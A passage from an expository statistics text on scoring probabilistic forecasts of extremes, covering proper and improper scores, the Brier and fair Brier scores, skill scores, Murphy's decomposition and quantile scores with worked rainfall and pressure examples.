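In Gneiting and Raftery's counterexample, the true distribution is standard normal and the false forecast is uniform between −ε and ε. The false forecast has the higher expected reward if ε is below √(log 2), about 0.83. With ε = 0.5, its expected reward is 0.383, compared with 0.282 for the true distribution, although 62 percent of outcomes fall outside its interval. Narrowing the interval further raises the expected reward towards 0.399. Because the reward is proportional to the forecast density at the outcome, the forecaster gains by moving probability to the peak of the true density, and probability left in the tail adds almost nothing to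 the expected reward.

The effect on tails is just as bad in the running example. The true exponential distribution has an average score of 0.050. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 10, and gives no probability to outcomes above 10, gets a better average score of 0.063, even though 37 percent of outcomes exceed 10.

The quadratic score makes the linear score proper by doubling the density at the outcome and subtracting the integral of the squared density, which is large for concentrated forecasts. The true density then scores 0.050 and the uniform forecast 0.026. Taking the logarithm of the density also gives a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery report that Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under regularity conditions, the logarithm is essentially the only proper score that depends on the forecast only through its density at the outcome.

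Even the logarithmic score can fail if the data take only discrete values, because a forecaster can put tall, thin spikes of density on those values. This problem emerged at a forecasting contest in Southampton in April 2005. Rain gauges also record in fixed steps, so rainfall forecasters could exploit the score in the same way. This does not work with scores that use the distribution function F instead of the density, including both of the scores that Shaby and Reich recommended.

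Gneiting and Raftery also tested several scores on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead between January and June 2000. Each forecast was an ensemble of five runs of a weather model from different starting conditions. The average of the five runs had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars, but the typical standard deviation within an ensemble was only 2.13 millibars, so their spread was too small. Gneiting and Raftery therefore used a normal forecast centred on the ensemble average, with a standard deviation r times the ensemble's. Since 3.30 divided by 2.13 is about 1.55, the best r is probably near 1.55. For each score, they then found the r between 0 and 5 that gave the best average score.

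| Score | Proper | Best value of r |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked probability score | Yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | Yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | Yes | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | Yes | 2.41 |
| Linear score | No | 0.05 |
| Probability score | No | 0.02 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. The spherical score divides the density at the outcome by a measure of how concentrated the forecast is. The probability score is the forecast probability of values within one millibar of the observation, and meteorologists had used it to assess real ensembles. Both improper scores favoured forecasts that were far too confident. With r = 0.05, the typical forecast has a standard deviation of 0.11 millibars, about a thirtieth of the typical error.

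The four proper scores all corrected the forecasts in the right direction, but by different amounts. The difference matters most in the tail. For an ensemble with the typical spread of 2.13 millibars, the chance that the pressure is more than 10 millibars above the forecast average is 0.0019 with r = 1.62 and 0.026 with r = 2.41, about 14 times as large. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score, and here no value of r is likely to give the true distribution. Normal intervals meant to contain half the outcomes did so at r = 1.78, but those meant to contain 90 percent needed r = 2.11. This suggests that the errors had heavier tails than the forecasts, so a multiplier that suits the middle is too small for the extremes.

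Wilson, one of the inventors of the probability score, was not fully persuaded. In the slides *Another look at Proper Scoring Rules*, Wilson and Gneiting (2007) describe a further experiment on temperature forecasts for 209 Canadian stations. They changed the spread of the forecasts, and also cut off the tails and moved that probability to the centre. They end by asking whether properness matters more than convenience and ease of understanding, and whether "nearly proper" scores might do. The probability score would be a poor candidate, because the sea-level pressure forecast with the best probability score had almost no spread.

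Gneiting and Raftery have another example, which bears directly on the quantile score. It concerns 95 percent prediction intervals for a simulated series in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one. They compared three kinds of interval on 100,000 forecasts each:

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score (smaller is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution, given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
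| The same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| The narrowest on average with the right coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Choosing the narrowest interval with the right coverage would select the third, which saves width by shrinking to a single point when the next value is most uncertain. The interval score ranks the true interval first. It adds to the width a penalty for each outcome outside the interval, proportional to the outcome's distance from the interval. Apart from a constant factor, it is the sum of two quantile scores, one for each end of the interval.

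### Adding up scores over thresholds and levels

The construction that matters most for tails is simple. At any threshold z, the forecast gives a probability F(z) that the outcome is at most z, and the outcome settles whether it was. Any proper score for a yes-or-no event can therefore judge the forecast at z. Call that score s. The statistician chooses a weight w(z) of zero or more for each threshold and adds up the results:

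Σ w(z) s(F(z), y ≤ z),

where "y ≤ z" counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. With a continuous range of thresholds, the sum becomes an integral.

The total is proper because the expected penalty at each threshold is smallest when F(z) is the true probability, and the true distribution gives the true probability at every threshold. The argument fails if the weights depend on the outcome, for instance if the statistician counts only the cases that turned out extreme. Gneiting and Raftery credit the construction to Matheson and Winkler (1976). With the Brier score and equal weights on all thresholds, the total is the CRPS.

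The same argument works for quantiles. Applying a proper quantile score to the forecast quantile at each level between 0 and 1, then adding up the results with any nonnegative weights, also gives a proper score. With Shaby and Reich's recommended quantile score and equal weights, the total is half the CRPS.

The two scores in the 2012 recommendation are the simplest cases, with all the weight on a single threshold or a single level. As scores for a whole distribution they are proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts that agree at that threshold or level get the same score. In the running example, the exceedance curves of the true distribution and the rival cross near 22.5, so the Brier score at the crossing point is the same for both. A sum of Brier scores over only the thresholds above 20 can detect any error in F above 20, but it does not penalize the rival's absurd negative values.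 A sum is strictly proper only if it puts some weight on every interval of thresholds.

The weights determine which thresholds most affect the total. Suppose a statistician adds up the Brier scores for exceeding 20, 30, 40 and 50 with equal weights, and the rival's expected total is 0.0016 above that of the true distribution. The rival's probability has its largest relative error at 50, but that threshold accounts for only 3 percent of the gap because the Brier score squares differences between small probabilities. If the weight at 50 is 100 times as large as the others, that threshold accounts for about three quarters of the gap. Both totals are proper, but the larger weight adds no information about outcomes above 50 and multiplies the chance variation in that part of the score by 100.

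### How far the paper supports the 2012 recommendation

Gneiting and Raftery show that both scores Shaby and Reich recommend are proper, so a false model never has a better expected score than the true one. The Brier score is strictly proper for the probability of a single event, and the quantile score is a special case of the paper's theorem on proper scores for quantiles. The paper also shows that users may weight the thresholds or levels that matter to them.

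Mean squared error is also proper, so propriety alone gives no reason to replace it. The recommended scores are preferable because they can judge a chosen point in the tail instead of the mean, which follows from their formulas without the theorem. Shaby and Reich's phrase "discussed and justified" is therefore too strong if they mean justified for tails.

Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report doesn't cover block maxima or extreme value distributions, and its examples use ordinary pressure readings and simulated series. They don't claim that a score focused on the tail ranks models better. The closest they come is a remark that the weights in a version of the CRPS for several variables can encourage a forecaster "to concentrate her efforts on the important ones", meaning the important thresholds. For forecasts of a single quantity, they suggest the ordinary CRPS, which covers the whole distribution,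 as a standard score.

The paper's only comment about extreme cases describes the CRPS as "less sensitive to extreme cases or outliers" and counts this in its favour. In the pressure study, the logarithmic score gave the largest multiplier because it penalizes outcomes that a forecast made very unlikely, and in some cases the ensemble had almost no spread. Gneiting and Raftery were worried about a few overconfident forecasts, not rare outcomes, but someone who wants to test a tail may need some of the sensitivity that they wanted to reduce.

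They also do not determine which proper score to use. The report refers readers to a 1996 paper by Robert Winkler for this and makes scattered remarks on particular scores. The choice matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. For example, suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 10, and we compare the normal forecast with an exponential forecast with mean 11. The table shows how much each forecast's expected Brier score exceeds that of the true distribution.

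| Threshold | Normal, mean 10 | Exponential, mean 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00054 | 0.00073 |
| 30 | 0.00073 | 0.00024 |
| 50 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |

The normal forecast is better at a threshold of 20, and the exponential forecast is better at 30 and 50. More data would make each result more certain, but the ranking would still depend on the threshold. A study that reports only one threshold can therefore make either forecast look better, and neither the 2005 report nor Shaby and Reich's comment gives a rule for choosing the threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel advise fitting the score to the application, which for a flood engineer means the water levels at which the defences fail.

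To keep the mathematics simple, Gneiting and Raftery's theorem on quantiles assumes that the true distribution has finite moments of all orders and a distribution function that rises strictly over the whole real line. A GEV distribution with a positive shape ξ has finite moments only of orders below 1/ξ, and its distribution function is flat below a lower bound. One with a negative shape has an upper bound. Only the GEV with a shape of exactly zero meets both conditions, so the theorem as stated leaves out most of the distributions for extremes that Shaby and Reich had in mind.

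The gap does not matter because the conclusion holds without these assumptions. If two models forecast q and r for the same quantile, their quantile scores for the same outcome never differ by more than the distance between q and r, however large the outcome is. The expected difference is therefore finite even if the outcome has an infinite mean, and the true quantile still does at least as well in expectation as any other forecast. The Brier score needs no condition on the tail.

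## Scoring the probability of exceeding a threshold with the Brier score

The Brier score tests a forecast at one threshold. The statistician computes it in four steps.

1. Choose a threshold z before looking at the outcomes in the test set.
2. For each case, find the forecast probability of exceeding it, p = 1 − F(z). If the model has a formula for F, this value is exact. If it produces simulated draws, p is the share of draws above z.
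3. Charge a penalty of (1 − p)² if the outcome exceeded z and p² if it did not.
4. Average the penalties over all cases.

At the station whose yearly maximum rainfall was between 42 and 59 mm in nine years and 150 mm in a tenth, a threshold of 100 mm was exceeded once. A model that puts the chance of exceeding it at 0.02 every year has a penalty of 0.0004 in each of the nine ordinary years and 0.9604 in the tenth, for an average of 0.0964. A model that puts the chance at 0.08 averages 0.0904 and so does better. Over ten ordinary years the averages would be 0.0004 and 0.0064, and the first model would do better. The comparison still depends on one storm, as it did under mean squared error, but no longer on how far the storm exceeded the threshold, so a storm of 101 mm would give the same scores.

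### The expected score

If q is the true probability of exceeding the threshold, the penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If the true probability of exceeding the threshold is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)², since both sides expand to q − 2pq + p². As with any squared error, the first term on the right is a variance that no forecaster can reduce. The second is zero only when p = q, so the score is strictly proper for this probability.

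In the running example, the expected score at a threshold of 30 is 0.0473 for the true distribution and 0.0480 for the rival. At 50 the scores are 0.00669 and 0.00674.

Even the true forecast does not score 0, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the belief that a perfect model does among the common errors. An observed score of 0 more likely indicates a mistake, because every forecast would have to be exactly 0 or 1. A lower score at a higher threshold also does not mean better forecasting. The true forecast's score is seven times lower at 50 than at 30 only because the event is rarer. Ferro (2017) warns against misreading this effect in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*.

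### Choosing the threshold

A threshold can be a physical amount or a quantile of each place's own history. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) gives 30 mm of rain in an hour and winds of 90 km/h as examples of physical thresholds that warning systems use. A physical threshold suits a user whose losses depend on the amount itself, such as the owner of a dike of known height. But exceeding the same physical threshold is common in some places and almost impossible in others. Where it is almost impossible, every sensible forecast scores near zero, so the wettest or windiest places determine the average score.

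A local quantile makes the event about equally common everywhere, so every place contributes to the score. Baggio and Muzy use local quantiles in their tests, with a separate threshold for each weather station in southeastern France. Rain fell in only about 8 percent of hours there, so they computed the quantiles from wet hours alone. Rainfall therefore exceeded the 0.95 quantile in about 0.4 percent of all hours. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2019), in *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models*, also made the threshold depend on the season. They subtracted the seasonal cycle from 23,741 midday temperatures at Hannover, so an extreme value could occur in any month.

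Exceeding a threshold set at a local quantile may be harmless. In a dry region, for example, drains may easily handle the 0.99 quantile of rainfall. Averaging scores across thresholds can also hide which extreme a model predicts well. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (Delefosse, Charantonis and Béréziat, 2026) averages the Brier scores at matching low and high quantiles, such as 1 and 99 percent, so a model that is good at cold extremes and poor at hot ones would get a middling result.

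A local quantile used as the threshold should come from a period before the test data. If the statistician computes the 0.98 quantile from the test outcomes, about 2 percent of them will exceed it however extreme they are. An unusually stormy decade would then raise the threshold instead of counting against a model that predicted few storms.

### Probabilities from simulated draws

Many models forecast with an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes. When the ensemble is small, the plain Brier score favours forecasts that understate the probability of rare events.

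Suppose a model supplies m independent draws, each with probability p of exceeding the threshold. The share of draws that exceed it varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/m, and this adds to the expected score:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/m.

The last term shrinks as p approaches zero, so a forecaster can gain by understating a small probability. Whenever q is at most 1/(2m), the best choice is p = 0. Ferro gives an example with 50 draws and an event that occurs 1 percent of the time, where ensembles that never forecast the event have the best average score.

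In the running example at a threshold of 50, an ensemble of 50 draws from the true distribution has an expected score of 0.00683. An ensemble of 50 draws from the rival has 0.00674, so the false forecast scores better. The true distribution scores better only with about 150 draws or more.

The fair Brier score removes this bias. If p̂ is the share of draws above the threshold and y is 1 or 0 for the outcome, the score is

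(p̂ − y)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1).

The subtracted term averages p(1 − p)/m, so the expected score is the same as if the model had supplied infinitely many draws. If 2 of 50 draws exceed the threshold and the event does not happen, the plain score is 0.0016 and the fair score is 0.0008. If only one draw exceeds it in the same case, the fair score is zero, just as it would be if none had. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* shows that any fair score for such ensembles must have this property, since otherwise forecasters of rare events could gain by reporting a probability of zero.

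The correction assumes that the draws are independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) makes the same point about the fair version of the CRPS. Draws from a Bayesian model often come from a chain in which neighbouring values are similar, which makes the correction too small. The simplest remedy is to take many draws. With 10,000 independent draws, the extra term in the example is below 0.000001, far less than the gap of 0.000045 between the two forecasts. If the model has a formula for the exceedance probability given its parameters, the statistician can instead compute that probability for each parameter draw and average the results.

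Some evaluators leave the score uncorrected. *Ensemble forecasts*, a page in the documentation of the Python package scoringrules, argues that decision makers usually have only the draws and not the distribution behind them, so the package scores the draws as they are by default. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, also scores its ensemble at its actual size, while Delefosse and colleagues use the fair version to compare ensembles of different sizes. The fair score or a very large number of draws is better for comparing statistical models of extremes, because the question is which distribution is right, and the number of draws reflects only how much computing time was used.

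### Why errors near zero cost so little

At a threshold of 50, the rival understates the probability of exceedance by a factor of about 200, yet its expected score is less than 1 percent worse than that of the true forecast. The expected penalty for an error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the true probability q, so the penalty for understating q is at most q², which is what a forecast of zero would receive. This maximum is tiny when q is small, and here it is 0.000045.

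Overstating a probability has no such limit. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A forecast of zero therefore scores better than any forecast above 2q. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this a fatal flaw. If an event has a true probability of 1/10, a forecast of 0 gets a better score than a forecast of 1/4, even though the event regularly occurs and a forecast of 0 rules it out. The same happens with a true probability of 1/1000 and forecasts of 0 and 1/400. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the score.

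Jewson appeals to intuition, which a theorem that Schervish proved in 1989, and that Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps explain. Suppose the owner of a riverside warehouse can protect the stock before a possible flood, at a cost that is a fraction c of the loss a flood would cause. This fraction is the cost-loss ratio, and the owner does best to pay for protection when the probability of a flood is above c. If the flood loss is 1, an owner who relies on the forecast wastes c by protecting when no flood comes, and loses 1 − c more than necessary by failing to protect when one does. Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these losses over owners with different cost-loss ratios, and that proper scores differ only in the weights.

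The Brier score puts equal weight on every ratio between 0 and 1. The rival's forecast of 0.00003 leads to the wrong decision only for owners whose ratio lies between 0.00003 and 0.0067, which is less than 1 percent of the range. An owner with a ratio of 0.001 should pay 0.001 of the potential loss for protection, but under the rival forecast goes without it and faces an expected loss of 0.0067 of the potential loss, nearly seven times as much. People who guard against rare disasters are often in this position, because protection is cheap compared with what they could lose. The Brier score gives them no more weight than owners whose protection costs half the value of the stock.

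The figure of "less than 1 percent worse" also makes the score look weaker than it is. If the statistician counts only the owners with ratios below 0.01, the rival's expected score becomes 51 percent worse than the true forecast's. But the difference between the two scores stays the same in every case, because owners with higher ratios make the same decision under both forecasts, and dropping them subtracts the same amount from both scores. The percentage gap is therefore a poor guide. The statistician should instead compare the difference with how much it varies from case to case, which determines how many cases the comparison needs.

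### The logarithmic score for rare events

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It gives the ratio c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so an owner with a ratio of 0.001 counts about 250 times as much as one with a ratio of 0.5. The table compares the two scores for four forecasts of exceeding 50 in the running example.

| Forecast probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
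|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 (true) | 0.00669 | 0.040 |
| 0.015 | 0.00676 | 0.043 |
| 0.00003 (rival) | 0.00674 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 0.00674 | infinite |

The Brier score ranks the forecast of 0.015, about twice the true probability, behind both the rival forecast and a forecast of zero, while the logarithmic score ranks it well ahead of both. Both scores rank the true forecast first, so they differ only in how they rank the false ones.

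*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains the difference for small errors through the curvature of the expected score. The penalty for an error of p − q is about (p − q)² under the Brier score for any q, but about (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)) under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty for the same small error is therefore 37 times as large at q = 0.0067 as at q = 0.5.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compare the scores at a true probability of 0.001, chosen to resemble the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the 2009 disaster. They suggest that the logarithmic score may be right when an overconfident forecast could put lives at risk, and the Brier score when overconfidence is less dangerous. This advice is more useful than Jewson's because it ties the choice of score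 to the consequences of the error.

A serious practical drawback of the logarithmic score is that its average becomes infinite if a single forecast gives probability zero to an event that happens, however good the other forecasts are. If a forecast is made from 50 independent draws from the true distribution, no draw exceeds a threshold of 50 in 71 percent of cases, so the forecast probability of exceeding it is zero. A generalized extreme value distribution with a negative shape also gives probability zero above its upper bound. An infinite penalty is reasonable when a model really rules out something that happened, but not when the zero comes from having too few draws. The logarithmic score therefore works best for models with a formula for the exceedance probability.

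Baggio and Muzy worked out how both scores behave as events become rarer. They compared forecasts from a classifier, which is trained only on whether each past outcome exceeded the threshold, with forecasts from a distributional model, which is fitted to the amounts themselves and then used to calculate the probability of an exceedance. They assumed that the outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both normally distributed, and that there is enough training data to include many exceedances.

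Under these assumptions, both the Brier score and the logarithmic score favour the distributional model over the classifier when the event is sufficiently rare. As the event becomes rarer, the gap between the models' expected Brier scores shrinks towards zero, while the gap between their logarithmic scores approaches a constant that depends on the classifier and the amount of training data. When the Brier score is divided by the score of a forecast that always gives the event's long-run frequency, the classifier's estimation error grows as the event becomes rarer.

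Baggio and Muzy then tested neural networks of both kinds on three years of French weather data, forecasting one to six hours ahead. For wind one hour ahead, the logarithmic scores were 0.095 for the classifier and 0.085 for the distributional model at a threshold exceeded in 5 percent of hours, and 0.019 and 0.010 at a threshold exceeded in 0.5 percent of hours. For rain six hours ahead, at a threshold exceeded in about 0.4 percent of hours, the scores were 0.031 and 0.019. A constant forecast of 0.004 would score about 0.026, so the classifier did worse than that. The Brier score also showed the classifier doing worse than the long-run frequency forecast at the rarest rainfall thresholds, while the distributional model did better. Baggio and Muzy computed these scores partly on data they had also used to decide when to stop training, which probably makes both models look slightly better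 than they are but is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

### Skill scores

Because the Brier score depends so much on how rare the event is, forecasters often report a skill score, which compares a forecast with a simple reference:

skill = 1 − (average score of the forecast)/(average score of the reference).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast as good as the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The usual reference is climatology, a forecast based only on how often the event has occurred in the past. If the event's long-run frequency is q, climatology has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q).

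Siegert and colleagues call climatology a serious benchmark because a physical weather model may not produce extremes as often as they occur. In their Hannover study, a simple formula that predicted tomorrow's temperature anomaly from today's outperformed a statistically uncorrected weather model over some range of thresholds.

Skill also tends to fall as events become rarer. In Baggio and Muzy's analysis, if the predictable part and the noise vary equally, even the true forecast loses somewhat more than half its skill each time the event becomes ten times rarer. A drop in skill from one threshold to the next therefore doesn't show that the model handles the more extreme events badly.

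A forecast can have positive skill simply because of the climatology chosen as the reference. Suppose that half the stations exceed 30 mm on 10 percent of days and the other half on 1 percent. A forecaster who knows only these two frequencies has an expected Brier score of 0.0500. A reference that uses the overall frequency of 5.5 percent everywhere scores 0.0520, so the forecaster has a skill of 4 percent without predicting any weather. The reference should use each station's own frequency. *GenCast* uses a single frequency for all locations, which works if the thresholds are local quantiles. It estimates that frequency from the test data, so the reference has the advantage of being based on how often the event actually happened.

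Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even if the score behind them is proper. Suppose, as an extreme example, that there is a single forecast, the reference probability is 0.1, and the forecaster believes the true probability is 0.3. The skill score divides the forecaster's penalty by the reference's penalty, which is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. The same penalty therefore counts 81 times as much when the event does not happen, and the forecaster gets the best expected skill by reporting about 0.005 instead of 0.3.

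Gneiting and Raftery credit Murphy with showing in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The average score of the reference then hardly varies, so dividing by it barely affects which forecast scores best. They reject a later claim that the Brier skill score is proper without this qualification.

For rare events, a sample is large only if it contains many events. With 300 cases and a true probability of 0.0067, the expected number of exceedances is two, and the chance of none is 13 percent. If the reference frequency comes from those same cases and none exceeds the threshold, the reference forecast has a Brier score of zero and the skill score is undefined.

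On any one set of cases, skill and the Brier score rank two models with the same reference in the same order. The rankings can differ if skill is computed separately at each station and then averaged, because stations with few events can dominate the average. It is safer to add up the model's scores and the reference's scores over all stations, then divide once. Delefosse and colleagues average skill across weather variables, which is less risky because each variable's score already covers a global grid over many forecasts.

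### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A single average does not show why a forecast scored well or badly. Murphy's 1973 decomposition splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To compute them, the statistician groups the cases by forecast probability and compares each group's probability with how often the event happened in that group. The table gives an invented example of 1,000 days, with rainfall above the threshold on 50 of them.

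| Forecast probability | Days | Exceedances | Observed frequency | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.00008 | 0.00128 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 24 | 0.16 | 0.00054 | 0.00182 |
| 0.40 | 50 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.00008 | 0.00481 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.0079 |

The calibration error of a group is the squared difference between its forecast probability and its observed frequency, multiplied by its share of the days. Meteorologists call the sum over groups reliability, and smaller is better. Resolution is the same sum with the overall frequency of 0.05 in place of the forecast probability. It is large if the model separates dangerous days from safe ones. Uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and depends only on the outcomes. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0007 − 0.0079 + 0.0475 = 0.0403. The skill relative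 to climatology is (0.0079 − 0.0007)/0.0475, or 15 percent.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simpler way to read these numbers. He replaces each forecast with the observed frequency of its group, so that 0.02 becomes 0.01, 0.10 becomes 0.16 and 0.40 becomes 0.36. This recalibrated forecast has a Brier score of 0.0396. The calibration error is the original forecast's score minus the recalibrated score, and the resolution is climatology's score minus the recalibrated score.

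In the running example, each model gives the same probability in every case, so there is only one group and resolution is zero. The rival's excess score of 0.0007 at a threshold of 30 is entirely calibration error. Models of yearly maxima that give a station the same distribution every year also have zero resolution at that station, so their resolution can come only from differences between stations.

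The decomposition becomes unreliable for rare events. Even if a group of n days is perfectly calibrated, its observed frequency differs by chance from the forecast probability p, with an expected squared difference of p(1 − p)/n. The estimated calibration error is therefore too large on average. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that the usual estimators of all three parts are biased and describes corrected versions.

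Grouping forecasts into bins is another source of error. Stephenson (2008) points out that early studies grouped forecasts by the exact probability issued, as in the table, while most later ones use bins such as 0 to 0.1. With bins, the three parts need not add up to the Brier score. The problem is worse in the tail, because a bin from 0 to 0.1 combines forecasts of 0.0067 and 0.00003, which a test of the tail should distinguish.

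### The size of the exceedance

The Brier score depends on the outcome only through whether it exceeded the threshold. Scaling up the rival's probabilities above 50 can make the frequency exactly right without correcting the severity. The forecast then has the same Brier score at 50 as the true distribution on every data set, but it gives values above 60 a probability of 0.00006, when the true probability is 0.0025, about 40 times as large. If the threshold is the height of a dike, you can't tell from the score whether the model predicts that water will go over the top by a few centimetres or by several metres.

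## Scoring a high quantile with the quantile score

The quantile score measures how far an outcome lies from a forecast level, which the Brier score ignores. If the forecast quantile at level α is q and the outcome is y, the penalty is

α(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if it is not.

At level 0.99, a rainfall forecast of 100 mm has a quantile score of 9.9 if 110 mm falls and 0.1 if 90 mm falls, where lower scores are better.

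1. Choose the level α before looking at the outcomes in the test set.
2. For each case, find the forecast quantile, the value q at which F(q) = α. For a GEV distribution with location μ, scale σ and nonzero shape ξ, it is μ + (σ/ξ)((−log α)^(−ξ) − 1).
3. Charge the penalty above.
4. Average the penalties over all cases.

At the earlier station, nine ordinary yearly maxima average 50 mm and the tenth is 150 mm. A model whose 0.99 quantile is 100 mm gets a penalty of 0.5 in an average ordinary year and 49.5 in the stormy one, for an average of 5.4. A model whose quantile is 140 mm gets penalties of 0.9 and 9.9, for an average of 1.8. If the storm had brought 300 mm, both models' penalties for that year would have been much larger, but they would still have differed by 39.6, because the size of an outcome above both forecasts doesn't affect which one does better.

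When a model supplies simulated draws instead of a formula, the statistician estimates the quantile by sorting the draws and taking the value at the right position. *Post-processing of wind gusts from COSMO-REA6* does this with 10,000 draws per forecast and the "median-unbiased" rule, whose estimate is about as likely to be above the true quantile as below it. For level α and m sorted draws, the rule uses position αm + (α + 1)/3. For level 0.99 and 10,000 draws, that is 9,900.66, about two thirds of the way from the 9,900th draw to the next.

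The number of draws matters more than the rule for estimating the quantile from them. In the running example, the true 0.99 quantile has an expected score of 0.461. Estimating it from 10,000 independent draws from the true distribution adds about 0.0005 to that score, and using 100 draws adds 0.044. With 50 draws, the rule gives position 50.2, which is past the last draw, so the best available value is the largest draw. That draw is typically near the 0.986 quantile.

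### The decision behind the score

Suppose a town hires pumps before each storm season. Each unit of capacity it doesn't need costs 1, and each unit it lacks costs 99. If it hires capacity q, its total cost is 100 times the quantile score at level 0.99. One more unit saves 99 if the capacity needed is above q and wastes 1 if it is not, so the town should keep adding units while the chance of needing more than q is above 1 in 100, which means hiring up to the 0.99 quantile.

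The same reasoning helps to choose the quantile level. If a shortage costs c times as much per unit as a surplus, the right level is c/(c + 1), which is 0.95 when c = 19 and 0.999 when c = 999.

The 99-to-1 penalty does not favour forecasters who exaggerate, because outcomes fall below the true 0.99 quantile 99 times as often as above it. The small, frequent penalties for forecasting too high therefore offset the large, rare ones for forecasting too low. In the running example, a forecast of 100 for the 0.99 quantile is almost never too low, but its expected score is 0.90, about twice that of the true quantile.

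The pump example assumes that losses grow in proportion to the shortfall, but flood damage rarely does. It may be zero until the water reaches the doorsteps and then rise steeply. The theorem that justifies the quantile score allows for such losses.

### Why the true quantile scores best

Let s be any nondecreasing function, such as the damage done by an outcome of a given size, and apply it to both the forecast and the outcome. The penalty becomes

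α(s(y) − s(q)) if y is above q, and (1 − α)(s(q) − s(y)) if it is not.

The ordinary quantile score is the case s(y) = y. By Theorem 6.1 in Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 report, the true quantile at level α minimizes the expected penalty for every such s. The proof below is a rearrangement of theirs.

Let t be the true quantile, so that the outcome is at or below t with probability α. Suppose a forecaster reports a lower value r, and let D = s(t) − s(r), which is zero or more.

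1. If the outcome is above t, both forecasts were too low, and r costs αD more than t.
2. If the outcome is at or below r, both forecasts were too high, and r costs (1 − α)D less than t.
3. If the outcome is between them, r costs α(s(y) − s(r)) and t costs (1 − α)(s(t) − s(y)). The saving from reporting r is largest when s(y) is as small as possible, which is s(r), and it is then (1 − α)D.

So the penalty for reporting r instead of t is αD larger with probability 1 − α, and at most (1 − α)D smaller with probability α. The expected increase is at least (1 − α)αD − α(1 − α)D = 0. If r is above t, D is now s(r) − s(t). The penalty for r is then (1 − α)D larger with probability α and at most αD smaller with probability 1 − α, so the expected increase is again at least 0. If s is strictly increasing and outcomes can fall between r and t, the expected penalty is strictly larger for r than for t.

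Readers who look up the formula in the 2005 report will find a misprint. Gneiting and Raftery's general form, written as a reward for a forecast r and an outcome x, is

αs(r) + (s(x) − s(r))·1{x ≤ r} + h(x),

where 1{x ≤ r} is 1 if x is at most r and 0 otherwise, and h is any function of the outcome alone. With s(x) = x and h(x) = −αx this becomes (x − r)(1{x ≤ r} − α), the quantile score with its sign reversed. The report prints 1{x ≥ r} instead. Under the printed version, a forecaster who reports 46 at level 0.99 receives a reward of 9.9 when the outcome is 36, and could raise the reward without limit by reporting larger numbers.

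In 1996, Cervera and Muñoz proved the theorem for functions s that are straight lines and asked whether other proper scores for quantiles exist. Gneiting and Raftery showed that many do, but did not know whether their family included all of them. Statisticians have since shown that it does under mild conditions.

### Changing the scale

The most common reason to choose another s is to reduce the influence of very large values. If the forecast at level 0.99 is 100 mm, then with s(y) = y the score is 49.5 for a storm of 150 mm and 198 for a storm of 300 mm, four times as much. With s(y) = log y, the scores are 0.40 and 1.09.

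The logarithm also helps when a study pools stations. Suppose two stations have distributions of the same shape, with 0.99 quantiles of 50 mm and 300 mm, and a model's quantile is 20 percent too low at both. On the ordinary scale the excess penalty is six times as large at the wet station, so a few wet stations can dominate the average. On the logarithmic scale the two errors count equally. The statistician can also use a different function s at each station, because the theorem holds at each station separately, as long as the choice does not depend on the test outcomes.

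With a bounded s, the expected score is finite even if the outcome's mean is infinite. If the outcome has a shape ξ of 1 or more, the ordinary score has an infinite expected value for every forecast, although the expected difference between two forecasts' scores is still finite. With s(y) = y/(y + 50) for positive outcomes, for example, no penalty can exceed 1. For a generalized Pareto tail, s(y) = log y is enough, because log y has a finite mean whatever the value of ξ.

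A strongly bounded function provides this stability but gives little weight to errors in the far tail, which are the ones the user wanted to detect. Under y/(y + 50), for example, the step from 50 mm to 100 mm changes s by 0.17, and the step from 300 mm to 400 mm changes it by 0.03. Where s is completely flat, the score cannot distinguish forecasts at all.

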